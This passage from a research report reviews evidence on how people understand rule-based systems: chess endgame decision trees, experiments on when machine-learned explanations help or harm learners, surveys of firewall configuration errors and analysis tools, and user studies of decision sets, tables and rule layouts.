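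Even the correct trees could mislead readers. The experts had supplied an attribute for checkmate, but ID3 left it out because other attributes already gave the right answer in those positions. When White was already checkmated, the program would correctly answer that White could not win, but give as the reason that the king was in check or on the promotion square. Shapiro considered this a fault, since people were supposed to learn from the explanations. In another tree, one question never affects the result, because the top tree has already dealt with every position in which the answer would be yes. Someone who reads only that tree cannot tell this.

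### Who supplies the split

The expert's split contained much of the knowledge. ID3 needed only 61 examples to produce a perfect rule base with the split, and about 175 without it. When Shapiro gave ID3 the same 61 examples but no split, the resulting trees were right for 72 per cent of positions on average. Always answering "White wins" would be right for 62 per cent.

In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs* (1995), Brian Gaines tested whether a program could find a similar structure by itself. He used exception graphs, a more general form of ripple-down rules. In both, the last conclusion reached on a path is the one that counts. In a simple endgame with a rook against a knight, for example, the default "safe" covers 613 of 647 cases, and exceptions handle the other 34. Unlike paths in a tree, paths in the graph can also meet again, so the graph need not repeat a group of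 conditions that several paths share.

Gaines first had his program Induct learn a separate graph for each of Shapiro's nine sub-problems. The graphs were small, and he found that they showed the structure more clearly than the trees did. He then gave Induct all 3,196 distinct combinations of attribute values that occur in the endgame, without dividing them into sub-problems. The resulting graph largely reproduced the upper part of the experts' structure. It also added a sensible condition that the experts had probably taken for granted, that a delayed skewer matters only when the white king is not already in check. It matched their structure much less closely for 53 rare exceptions.

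This weakens the claim that an expert has to draw every boundary. But Gaines pointed out that the attributes still contained the experts' knowledge. Someone had already decided, for example, that it matters whether the black king blocks the rook, and had written a test for it. Shapiro doubted that he could have found an adequate set of attributes without first splitting the problem, so Induct was using attributes that came from the split, even though it was not given the split itself. Induct also could not name the groups it found, because its data contained only the basic attributes. Gaines himself judged the graph comprehensible but did not test it on other readers.

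For harder endgames, there may be no expert who can divide the problem into parts. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) chose king and two bishops against king and queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning sequences and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three responded, and all three asked for their comments to be kept private. The researchers thought the problem had awed the grandmasters, but they may have had other reasons not to reply, such as being busy. The project's alternative was to have programs invent the intermediate concepts. Stephen Muggleton developed two of these programs, Duce and Cigol, and later helped test whether people could learn from rules produced this way.

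### A test that involves readers

For a long time, researchers relied on rules of thumb to keep learned rules readable. Michie designed a rule language that accepted only chains of about seven tests. In early work on chess, Bain and Muggleton allowed at most seven plus or minus two clauses (single rules in a logic program) in each concept's definition. They took the number from Miller's estimate of memory span, but a clause can contain several conditions, and the limit applied to each definition, not the whole program.

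Michie also proposed a more demanding standard, which he called ultra-strong machine learning. To meet it, a program has to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the examples alone. In 2018 Muggleton and colleagues reported the first demonstration. People who saw a learned logic program along with the examples classified new cases better than people who saw only the examples.

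Ai and colleagues wanted to know whether such explanations could also do harm. They defined the effect of an explanation as a difference between two accuracies:

effect = accuracy on new cases after examples and explanation − accuracy on new cases after examples alone

A positive effect is called beneficial and a negative one harmful. Two proposed bounds, together called the "cognitive window", are meant to predict which effect will occur.

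The first bound concerns learning. The researchers assume that a person learns a rule by searching through possible rules, and that this search has a limit. Suppose each clause follows one of *m* templates, such as "*P* is true if *Q* and *R* are true", with at most *j* conditions. A learner has to fill the conclusion and each condition with one of *p* known concepts. There are then *m* × *p*¹⁺ʲ possible clauses. If everyone in a group can cope with at most *n* clauses, the largest space the group can search is

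*B* = *m*ⁿ × *p*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

The experiment used four templates, two concepts and at most two conditions, so there were 4 × 2³ = 32 possible clauses. Two clauses can be combined in 1,024 ways, four in 1,048,576, and seven in about 34 billion. The researchers predicted harm when the space for the explained rule was larger than *B*.

The second bound concerns use. To estimate the effort of applying a rule, the researchers ran it as a program and added up the cost of everything it had to evaluate:

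Cog(*P*, *q*) = the sum of *C*(*t*) over every term *t* that program *P* evaluates to answer question *q*

On the scale for mental effort, a variable scores 1, a constant scores 1 for each character in it, and a statement scores 1 plus the total for its parts. A noughts-and-crosses board has nine squares, so it scores 10. Finding one legal move scores 34: 12 for the question, 21 for the answer, which contains the board before and after the move, and 1 for the result "true". The researchers compared the score of the explained rule with that of a program that contained only the rules for moving and recognising a win. They expected no benefit if the explained rule scored at least as high, since people might as well work out the answer directly.

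### The Island Game

The researchers first used ordinary noughts and crosses, with students at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They found that the explanations had no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

They then disguised the game as the Island Game, which has three islands with three territories each. Every territory has one or more resources. A player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The territories correspond to the nine squares of noughts and crosses. The islands stand for three of the eight winning lines and the resources for the other five, so the two games have the same structure although they look different.

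A learning program called MIPlain produced the rules for the explanations. They use the concept of a pair, which means that a player holds two places in a winning line and the third is empty. In paraphrase:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent cannot win next turn and can block only one pair.
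- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you can win in two.

The third rule looks short here because it refers to the second. Written out in full, it has seven clauses.

Participants answered fifteen questions before training and fifteen afterwards, with five in each set for each length of win. The later questions were rotated or mirrored versions of the earlier ones. During training, everyone learned which of two moves was correct, but only one group saw explanations in words and pictures. Ai and colleagues kept the test short so that a session would last no more than an hour.

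They recruited 90 people through Mechanical Turk. To exclude those who already played very well and those who struggled with the interface, they compared the scores only of people who had started near the average, 29 in each group. The results fitted their predictions:

| Length of win | Clauses in the rule | Small enough to learn? | Cheaper than working it out? | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
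| One move | 1 | yes | no | no clear difference |
| Two moves | 2 | yes | yes | better scores (*p* = 0.028) |
| Three moves | 7 | no | yes | worse scores (*p* = 0.005) |

(The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect.)

On the three-move questions, the groups started at the same level, but the people who saw a correct explanation ended up playing worse. The researchers think these people learned only part of the rule. Someone who remembers "make exactly one pair" but forgets why could choose a pair that doesn't help, when trial and error might have found the right move.

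The participants' descriptions fit this account. Thirty people from Mechanical Turk and thirteen students from the University of Bamberg explained some of their moves in writing. None of the 86 answers about three-move wins met the researchers' standard for a good description. For two-move wins, 9 of the 23 answers from students who had seen explanations met it, compared with 1 of 9 from the other students. In the larger online sample, the difference was negligible (2 of 37 compared with 1 of 33). The student sample was too small to conclude much about scores, because only nine students started near the average and just two of those had trained without explanations.

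The harm is striking, but the evidence for the two bounds is weaker. Ai and colleagues used these written answers to estimate how many clauses people could cope with (two for the online participants and four for the students), then used the estimates to explain scores from the same experiment. Each bound also rests on one type of question. The three-move rule was longer than the others, but the positions were also harder. A fair test would vary the length of an explanation while keeping the task the same. The lack of benefit for one-move wins may only mean that there was little to explain.

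The trials also leave out most of what people had to do in the earlier cases. Participants studied a handful of rules for less than an hour, whereas Digital's maintainers spent months learning XCON. Choosing the right move shows that a person can apply a rule, but participants never had to find a faulty clause or predict the effect of a change. If three matching resources no longer counted as a win, for example, only the list of winning lines would need to change, because the meaning of "pair" and the strategies for two and three moves follow from it. Someone who had memorised the right moves might score well in the original game without realising this.

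### Simpler concepts first

If people fail on the long rule because they have to learn too much at once, teaching its parts first should help. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this on people with no programming background, using a sorting method. Participants had to arrange pieces of fruit by weight, comparing only two at a time on a balance.

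Merge sort depends on a simpler skill, merging two rows that are already in order. A person compares the first fruit in each row, moves the lighter one to a new row, and repeats until one row is empty, then adds the rest of the other row. Someone who can merge can sort any collection by merging single fruits into ordered pairs, pairs into fours, and so on. Some participants learned to merge before they learned to sort, and others learned to sort first.

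People who learned to merge before they learned to sort got better results. Some people rediscovered the strategy of dividing the fruit into smaller groups and combining them, and those who also saw explanations adapted their methods more successfully. Ai and colleagues argue that a learner who already understands merging has far fewer possible sorting rules to consider. In Shapiro's system, each finished tree similarly made the one above it simpler for ID3 to learn.

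It is less clear that this teaching order would have prevented the harm in the Island Game. Participants also saw explanations of one-move and two-move wins, and the three-move rule was built from the two-move rule, yet they did worse. They may have needed more practice with the simpler rule before they could treat it as a single chunk. The sorting trial cannot settle this, because it changed both the task and the teaching order.

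## Firewalls: rule-set size and mistakes in daily use

Unlike the chess researchers, network administrators have no table of correct answers to check their rules against. They write firewall rules by hand, change them for years, and may learn of a mistake only when something stops working. Hundreds of thousands of firewalls are in use, so researchers can compare large and small rule bases instead of following a single system over time.

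A firewall sits between networks and decides which traffic may pass. Data travel in packets, and each packet carries its source address, its destination and the service it is for, such as web or e-mail. The rules usually form a decision list, so the first one that matches a packet decides what happens to it. Suppose a company has these four rules:

| Order | From | To | Service | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
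| 1 | anywhere | web server | web | allow |
| 2 | company addresses (10.0.0.0 to 10.255.255.255) | anywhere | any | allow |
| 3 | guest wi-fi (10.4.7.0 to 10.4.7.255) | payroll server | any | block |
| 4 | anywhere | anywhere | any | block |

Rule 3 never takes effect. The guest addresses lie inside the company's range, so rule 2 has already let guests through to the payroll server. Swapping rules 2 and 3 fixes this. *Formal Checking of Multiple Firewalls* (2012) gives a similar example and the same fix.

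Users won't report a firewall rule that mistakenly allows access the way they would report losing access to a printer. A guest who can reach the payroll server, for example, has no reason to complain.

Al-Shaer and Hamed call this fault shadowing. Their classification, which *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) summarises, also includes rules that duplicate each other, rules that partly overlap, and pairs in which a broad rule covers a narrower one. Some of these are deliberate. For instance, rule 4 contradicts rule 1 about web traffic because rule 4 is meant to block whatever the other rules have not allowed.

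Rule order matters in a large minority of real access lists. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) found that 37.7 per cent of 11,088 access lists from a university campus contained at least two rules that would treat the same packet differently. Without pairs in which one rule lies wholly inside the other, the figure was about 18.6 per cent. In a large cloud network, 69 of 237 lists had overlapping rules, and 48 of those had more than 20 overlaps.

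### Two surveys of real firewalls

Companies keep their firewall rules secret, which makes surveys rare. Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University had access to some because he led the development of a program that audits them, and cofounded the company that sells it. Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined 37 rule sets from 2000 and 2001, all for Check Point's FireWall-1. They ranged from 5 rules to 2,671, with an average of 144. He calculated the complexity of each set as

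RC = rules + objects + interfaces × (interfaces − 1)/2

An object is a named address or group of addresses, such as "guest wi-fi", and works much like an intermediate concept. An interface connects the firewall to one network, so the last term counts the pairs of networks that traffic can pass between. Objects made up 968 of the average complexity of 1,121, so the measure depends much more on how many names administrators had defined than on how many rules they had written.

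Wool did not know what each company wanted its firewall to do, so, like an outside auditor, he checked each one for 12 errors that violate common security guidelines. One was letting any service in from outside. Another was defining an object with addresses on both sides of the firewall, which is dangerous because people write rules assuming that a name refers to only one side. Nine of the 12 errors each appeared in more than half of the firewalls. All the rule sets with three errors or fewer had a complexity below 100, but two other sets below 100 had at least six errors.

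Wool (2009), in *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, used a larger sample and added a second product, Cisco's PIX. PIX has a separate list for each interface and no comparable database of objects, so he needed a new measure:

FC for Check Point = rules × interfaces + objects

FC for PIX = lines in the configuration file − 50

Subtracting 50 allows for standard lines that have little to do with filtering. Wool also wanted the number of interfaces to count for more. For a Check Point firewall with 79 rules and 572 objects, the medians in his sample, going from 3 interfaces to 12 raises the old measure only from 654 to 717, but the new one from 809 to 1,520. He chose these weights by judgement and did not report whether the number of rules alone would have predicted errors just as well.

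| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the rule sets | 2000–2001 | 2003–2005 |
| Rule sets | 37 Check Point | 54 Check Point, 30 PIX |
| Kinds of error | 12 | 36 |
| Fitted number of errors | ln(RC) + 1.5 | 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10 |
| Prediction at complexity 100 | 6 | 6 |
| Prediction at complexity 1,000 | 8 | 14 |
| Prediction at complexity 10,000 | 11 | 22 |

The second survey counted each kind of error once per firewall, no matter how many rules caused it. About 42 per cent of the firewalls let in Microsoft file-sharing services, through which many internet worms spread. Over 80 per cent let more than 256 machines send e-mail directly to the outside.

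More complex rule sets had more errors in both surveys, but complexity predicted the number of errors only loosely. In *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, the journal version of the second survey, Wool (2010) drew lines one standard deviation above and below the fitted line. At a complexity of 1,000, the upper line is at about 21 errors and the lower line is at about 8.

The two surveys gave different results for newer software. In the first, firewalls running later versions averaged 7.2 errors, compared with 9.6 for earlier ones, and Wool attributed this to safer default settings. The second counted only errors in rules that people had written themselves, and the version made no clear difference. Safer defaults apparently prevented some errors but didn't help people write better rules.

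### Does size cause the mistakes?

Wool concluded that complex rule sets are "apparently too complex for their administrators to manage effectively". But larger rule sets could contain more errors even if administrators handled each rule as well in a large set as in a small one. If each rule has a 0.5 per cent chance of containing a particular error, a firewall with 50 rules has a 22 per cent chance of containing that error at least once, and a firewall with 500 rules has a 92 per cent chance.

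On Wool's fitted line, the predicted number of errors rises only from 14 to 22 when complexity grows tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. This does not suggest that administrators make more mistakes per rule in a larger set, although counting each kind of error once would hide repeated mistakes.

Large organisations differ from small ones in other ways. In the first survey, firewalls on Sun computers, which larger organisations favoured, tended to have the most errors. Wool suspected that these firewalls had longer histories and more administrators, as well as greater complexity. In the second survey, seven of the 36 errors could occur only if a rule covered more than 256 addresses, and a small company may not have that many. PIX firewalls also had about five fewer errors than Check Point firewalls of similar complexity. Wool suggested that people wrote less for PIX because its language was harder,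 but the two products' complexity formulas may not measure the same thing.

The sample included only organisations that wanted an audit and were willing to pay for one, some apparently because they already found their rules unmanageable. This selection probably inflated the overall error rates, but it could have strengthened or weakened the link between complexity and errors.

What counts as an error also depends on the auditor's standard. Wool noted that letting hundreds of machines send e-mail directly might suit a small company without its own mail server. In the four-rule example, his second survey would have counted rule 2 as an error because it allows any service to any destination. It would have missed the useless rule 3, because neither survey looked for hidden rules. An administrator can see that rule 2 is too broad by reading it alone, and may have written it in a hurry or on a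 manager's orders. Many of the errors are like this, so they are weak evidence that people failed to understand how rules interact.

A stronger study would compare firewalls that have similar ages, staff and rates of change and protect similar numbers of machines and services. It would count errors per rule, using each company's own policy to decide what counts as an error. Researchers could also follow the same firewalls as they grew, to see whether rules added to longer lists contained more mistakes.

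In *Management Plane Analytics*, Gember-Jacobson, Wu and colleagues (2015) studied network management in general, using more than 850 networks belonging to one online company. Staying within one company removes many differences between employers. Their quasi-experimental analysis, which estimates causes without assigning people to conditions, found that some practices operators had thought unimportant had a large effect on the health of a network. Administrators' opinions are therefore an uncertain guide to what causes trouble. The measures of rule-set usability described in Karlstad University's *Firewalls* agree closely with administrators' perceptions, but that agreement doesn't show that the measures predict mistakes.

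Wool recommended giving a new part of the network its own small firewall instead of adding rules to the main one. Neither survey tested this, and his formula does not predict fewer errors in total. A Check Point firewall with 400 rules, 8 interfaces and 1,000 objects has a complexity of 4,200 and about 19 predicted errors. If a company could divide these rules, interfaces and objects evenly between two firewalls, each firewall would have a complexity of 1,300 and about 15 predicted errors, or about 30 in total. The split might still be safer, because many of those would be the same error repeated on both firewalls, and each error would expose a smaller part of the network.

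### Letting a program read the list

Administrators may not need to understand a long rule list unaided if a program can examine it for them. The checker for ONCOCIN, a cancer-treatment program, listed every combination of conditions. A firewall checker cannot do this because a packet's addresses, port numbers and protocol take up 104 bits, which allow about 2 × 10³¹ combinations.

*Algorithms for Analysing Firewall and Router Access Lists* used a more compact form, the binary decision diagram, as early as 2000. This is a decision tree that tests one bit at a time and merges identical branches, so a small diagram can represent an enormous set of packets. To find hidden rules, a program can go down the list and subtract the packets that earlier rules have caught from those that the next rule describes. For rule 3 in the example, nothing is left, so the program reports that the rule is useless.

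Batfish, an open-source tool, can check that every line of a list matches some packets. It can also compare an old list with an edited one to find any traffic the two treat differently and the lines responsible, as Batfish's *Safely refactoring ACLs and firewall rules* shows. The courier's manager needed a comparison like this before adding rule 5.

Batfish can analyse a whole network as well as a single list. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, report that it can model a network of 2,735 devices and answer 100 questions about it in five minutes on a laptop. One engineer planned to change two devices, tested the plan with Batfish, and eventually found that ten needed changing. Brown and colleagues, who developed the tool, give examples like this one but no count of mistakes with and without it.

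Users still had to ask the right question and understand the answer. "These computers should reach those servers" might mean that every computer should reach every server, or only that at least one computer should reach at least one server. Batfish also reported many violations that were technically real but unimportant, such as traffic with forged addresses, and these could hide a serious fault. The developers responded with narrower questions and sensible default limits. They also began to show two packets side by side, one that passed and one that failed. If the packets differ only in their source port, the user knows to check how the rules handle source ports. Experts working with ripple-down rules get similar help from comparing two cases.

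Brown and colleagues say that engineers often leave old errors alone unless they are dangerous, because a correction might introduce another error. Many organisations also still make changes by typing them directly into a router, so a tool has no finished text to check beforehand. *Aether* (2026) reports that most open-source verification tools remain little used in working networks, with Batfish a notable exception. Some large companies do rely heavily on automated reasoning. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that one such tool supports about a billion checks a day across Amazon's cloud, though that figure is not specific to firewalls.

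A program's answer also depends on how accurately it models the firewall. *Semantics-Preserving Simplification of Real-World Firewall Rule Sets* (2016) found that many analysis tools could not interpret the conditions in real rules. Accuracy is still a concern. According to *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026), the operators of Alibaba's verifier have called for an automated way to test it against manufacturers' actual software and find out why their results differ.

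### Where to put a new rule

Even with a perfect model of the current list, an administrator cannot work out from it what a new rule should override. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents*, interviewed university staff who found it impractical to look for conflicts by hand. The staff instead installed new rules and fixed conflicts when users complained. This method can catch a rule that blocks too much, but it will usually miss one that allows too much.

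Their own system, Xumi, uses a language model to turn a request in English into rules, then searches the existing lists for conflicts. It considers only the packets that reach each old rule and only the routes that the traffic can take. Without these two checks, false alarms reduced accuracy by about 70 per cent. The administrator decides which rule should take priority, since this may depend on business reasons that are not in the lists.

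Mondal and colleagues designed a way to get that decision without making the administrator read the list. When the administrator wants to add the guest rule to the other three, the program finds a packet from the guest wi-fi to the payroll server and asks the administrator whether the firewall should allow or block it. If the answer is "block", the new rule has to go above rule 2. In a longer list, the program starts with the middle rule among those that overlap the new one, and each answer eliminates half of the remaining positions. A hundred overlapping rules would need about seven questions.

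The administrator then judges one example at a time, which takes far less working memory than comparing a hundred rules. But the prototype could place a rule only at the top or bottom of a list. Mondal and colleagues tried it on a small invented network and did not test whether working administrators would answer the questions correctly.

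## Experiments on the size and form of rule sets

Wool's surveys could not separate the effect of a firewall's rule set size from the effects of its age, its staff or the kind of company that owned it. An experimenter can isolate one factor by giving similar people versions of a small model that differ only in that factor and comparing their answers. The results are of practical interest to machine learning researchers because a learning program can often find several rule sets that fit the same data about equally well, and it can pick a readable one only if it has a computable measure of readability. The usual measure is the number of rules or conditions, on the assumption that people find smaller models easier to understand.

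In 2000, Pazzani complained that there had been "no study that shows that people find smaller models more comprehensible" (quoted in Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*). Several researchers have tested the idea since then, all with models small enough to fit on a page or a screen.

### Tables, trees and rules

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) ran one of the first of these tests in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*. They showed people credit-scoring models as decision tables, decision trees or rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the output for each, and in a "single-hit" table every case matches exactly one row. The table of courier routes near the start of this report is an example.

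Participants classified a case, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded participants' accuracy, response time and confidence. People answered more accurately with the tables and preferred them. With larger models of any kind, answers tended to be slower, less accurate and less confident, though Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that this link was weaker in parts of the study. Huysmans and colleagues suggested that a model stops being useful in practice beyond some level of complexity.

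A single-hit table probably did well because the reader needs only one row to classify a case and can check a general statement by scanning a column. This advantage may not last as models grow, because each added yes-or-no condition can double the number of rows, and a full table soon becomes too long to read. The participants were all business students who had never used any of the three formats, as Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) note in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* People who regularly read decision trees might have done better with trees. *RuleMatrix* (2018), which presents a tool for displaying rules, cites other studies that disagree about tables.

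Piltaver and colleagues looked more closely at what makes a tree hard. They put 98 questions to 69 people, including both experts in data analysis and beginners. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves (end points), and each question in a tree had two to four possible answers. The most important influence they measured was "question depth", which is how far down the tree a person had to go to answer the question. In the courier's tree, for example, a 25 kg crate needs one step, because the first question is whether the parcel is over 20 kg, while a light box of medicine needs three, even though the size of the tree hasn't changed.

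The number of leaves therefore misses the influence that mattered most, because it doesn't account for the question someone is using the tree to answer. A huge tree could be easy to use if most cases reach a leaf near the top, but it would still be hard for someone who wanted to find every path to one output.

### Meals and medicines for aliens

Two later studies used a single format, the decision set, and varied its parts. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) was the first. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is a larger version of that study by mostly the same researchers, so it is not an independent check.

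In one setting, the researchers told participants that a machine-learning system had studied a group of aliens and worked out what each liked to eat in different circumstances. In the other, the system had worked out which drugs suited each alien's symptoms. Using aliens kept participants from relying on what they already knew about food or medicine. Every question concerned a different alien, so participants could not apply what they learned about one alien to the next. An on-screen dictionary explained the categories, for example that bagels, rice and pasta are grains.

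Lage and colleagues print a decision set of two lines, which in full sentences would read:

1. If the alien is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny, it should get spices, or vegetables with grains.
2. If the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm, it should get dairy or vegetables.

Suppose a grumpy alien is nodding in the sunshine. In the *simulation* task, the participant must recommend a meal. Rule 1 applies because the alien is nodding and it is sunny. Rule 2 doesn't apply because it is not raining and the alien is not calm. Either a spice or carrots with rice would therefore be a correct answer.

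In the *verification* task, the participant sees a recommendation, such as milk, and says whether it suits the alien. Milk does not, because only rule 2 leads to dairy and that rule does not apply. In the *counterfactual* task, the participant says whether the verdict would change if one fact were different, such as if it were raining. Without the sun, rule 1 would no longer apply, but rule 2 would, because the alien is grumpy. Milk would then suit the alien, so the answer is yes.

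These tasks all concern one alien at a time. A calm alien matches both rules, and one allows spices alone while the other doesn't, but a participant could answer all three questions without noticing the conflict. Finding such overlaps is part of whole-model inspection, which neither study tested. The counterfactual task changes the case and leaves the rules alone, whereas the courier's manager had to predict the effect of changing the rules.

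Narayanan and colleagues used only the verification task. They recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 452. Lage and colleagues used all three tasks, recruited 900 people and kept 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions, and many of these seemed to be rushing through for the money, so the results describe fairly careful readers.

### Seconds and mistakes

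Both studies varied the number of lines, the number of items in each output, the number of new concepts, and how often each condition appeared. A new concept was a made-up category such as "windy". Some questions defined it on a separate line, and others spelled it out wherever it applied. The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to answer correctly. Each cell shows the smaller and larger of the estimates for the two settings.

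| Change to the decision set | Range tested | Extra seconds, 2018 | Extra seconds, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2 to 10 lines | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more item in each output | 2 or 5 items | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 1 to 5 concepts | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| Defining the concepts separately instead of spelling them out | one or the other | 11.8 to 15.3 | 7.9 to 13.0 |
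| One more appearance of each condition | 1 to 5 times | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 |

Each new concept clearly added more time than an extra line or a repeated condition in both settings of both studies. The time added by an extra line was about two thirds smaller in the 2019 study than in the 2018 study, and was statistically significant in only one setting in 2019, so these figures are not constants of human reading. Each repetition of a condition added a little over two seconds in the 2018 study, but the effect in the 2019 study was too small to distinguish from chance. Lage and colleagues concluded that designers of learning programs, who had put much effort into keeping the lines of a decision set from overlapping, might do better to limit its length and the number of new concepts.

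The effects on accuracy were smaller and less consistent. In the 2018 study, each extra line lowered the share of correct answers by about 1.2 percentage points in the recipe setting and 1.7 in the medical one, where the result was clearer. Going from two lines to ten would therefore lower accuracy by about 9 to 14 points. (The researchers call this analysis a logistic regression, which would give changes in log-odds, but the estimates are too precise for that given so few answers, so they are almost certainly changes in the proportion correct.) Each extra concept seemed to raise accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that a harder problem may force people to slow down and think. In the 2019 study, none of the changes to the decision set had a clear effect on accuracy.

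Complexity can still be a problem even when people take their time. Both groups of researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded people who made mistakes in practice, so any difficulty was likely to appear as extra seconds. In pilot tests where people had to hurry, accuracy was much lower. Someone changing a firewall while users wait for their connection also has to hurry, so their situation is closer to the pilot tests.

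The kind of question also made a large difference to speed and accuracy. In the 2019 experiment on length, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, the same increase as adding 14 to 18 lines at the rate measured in that study. The odds of a correct answer were about a fifth or a quarter of the odds for simulation, so someone who got 90 per cent of the simulation questions right would have got about 62 to 69 per cent of the counterfactual ones right. Guessing cannot explain the difference, because counterfactual questions had only two possible answers and were easier to guess.

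Lage and colleagues think that people answered the harder questions by simulating first and then doing further work. This fits the suspicion that success at simulation is weak evidence of success at other tasks. Dealing with a small change to the facts of one case was noticeably harder than working out an answer from scratch, even with ten lines or fewer on the screen.

### A name or the whole condition?

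The researchers had expected separate definitions to save time. In one question from the 2018 study, the first line defines an alien as "windy" if it is checking the news or coughing. The alien is coughing and it is the weekend. The participant has to find the definition, conclude that the alien is windy, and apply that to the last line, which supports the recommendation of fruit and grains. In the spelled-out version, "checking the news or coughing" replaces "windy" throughout.

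People were faster when the concepts were spelled out than when they were defined separately, by 12 to 15 seconds in the first study and 8 to 13 in the second. They handled a few long lines faster than a larger number of short ones. Neither version clearly produced more correct answers. Participants in the 2018 study also seemed less happy with separate definitions, and in 2019 participants clearly shared this preference in one of the two settings.

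Part of the delay came from having more lines to read. The sets had three concepts on average, so defining them added about three lines. At the 2018 rate, three lines account for 10 or 11 of the 12 to 15 seconds. At the 2019 rate, they account for only about 3 of the 8 to 13. The rest must have gone on something else, perhaps finding the right definition and returning to the line that used it. Lage and colleagues suggest that highlighting the relevant terms might remove the delay, but they did not test this.

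These results refute the claim that abstraction always helps a reader, but the experimental conditions were unusually unfavorable to definitions. The researchers called the new concepts "cognitive chunks", after Miller's work on memory, but Miller's chunks come from learning, and participants had not already learned concepts such as "windy" for an alien that coughs. Each name was arbitrary and used for only one question. Every question also required participants to use every concept in the set, whereas a maintainer can often leave most definitions unread.

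Familiar names, such as "in check" in Shapiro's chess trees, may work better. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schmid and others in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes shortened simulation time. An intermediate concept therefore slows the first reading but may save the reader time later. A courier's clerk who meets "bulky" fifty times a day will save time overall, while someone who opens the rule base once to answer a complaint may be better off with kilograms and centimetres.

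### The same eighteen rules in four layouts

In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) tested whether the layout of rules affects how hard they are to understand. They showed every participant the same 18 rules, with up to three conditions each, in one of four layouts. They recruited 338 people and kept 303 in the analysis. The rules came from data on diabetes. In a pilot test, people had guessed the answers from what they knew about age and weight, so the researchers renamed the features after minerals and invented a disease.

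The first layout was ordinary text, in which a condition on calcium might come first in one rule and third in the next. The second used the same text but gave each mineral its own column. The third kept the columns but replaced the words with coloured marks whose position showed low, medium or high. The fourth used both marks and words.

Participants answered two kinds of question. One asked what the rules usually predicted for people with, say, high calcium. The other asked which value of a mineral was most common among the rules that predicted high risk. These are the average differences from ordinary text, which took people about 40 seconds per question:

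| Layout | Time, first kind of question | Time, second kind | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in columns | 18 seconds less | 7 seconds less | 0 to 3 points higher |
| Marks in columns | 19 seconds less | 11 seconds less | from 2 points lower to 2 higher |
| Marks and words in columns | 19 seconds less | 10 seconds less | 1 to 2 points higher |

Aligning the conditions nearly halved the time needed to answer the first kind of question, without changing the rules. Replacing words with marks saved little more time on those questions and a few more seconds on the second kind. A measure that counts rules or conditions would give all four layouts the same score.

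*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), an earlier version of the study, explains that the researchers had expected people to feel more confident with ordinary text because they were used to it. Confidence was instead slightly higher with the columns on the first kind of question and about the same on the second.

These questions come closer to whole-model inspection than the questions about aliens did, since people had to compare many rules at once. But they test what is common among the printed rules, not what the model would do across all patients, so a rule that applies to one patient in a thousand counts as much as one that applies to half. Columns also work only when the rules share few features. Eight minerals fit across a screen, but the properties of XCON's hundreds of components would not.

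### When longer rules seem more plausible

Counting rules and counting conditions can also give contradictory answers about which of two models is smaller. Fürnkranz and colleagues show two decision lists that different versions of a learning program produced from the same mushroom data. Both identify all 3,916 poisonous specimens without misclassifying an edible one. The first has 11 rules, most with a single condition, such as a foul smell. The second has 7 rules, but they average five conditions each and combine features of the cap, gills and stalk.

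| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 11 | 7 |
| Conditions in total | 13 | 35 |
| Longest rule | 2 conditions | 7 conditions |

A program that minimises the number of rules would choose the second list, and one that minimises the number of conditions would choose the first. The first is surely easier to use when foraging, but Fürnkranz and colleagues thought the second looked more convincing, because a single sign such as smell seems a weak reason to call a mushroom poisonous.

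Researchers showed people pairs of rules, one shorter and one longer, and asked which was more plausible. The rules in each pair reached the same kind of conclusion and covered similar numbers of examples. In one pair, the shorter rule classified a mushroom as edible by its smell, while the longer one used its gills, stalk, single ring and brown spores. The first experiment collected 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs.

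The researchers measured the rank correlation between rule length and plausibility, which is 1 if people always favour the longer rule more as the difference in length grows, and −1 if they do the opposite. The correlation was 0.37 for mushrooms, 0.20 for quality of life in cities, and close to zero for traffic accidents (0.05) and films (−0.01). People did not favour shorter rules on any of the four subjects.

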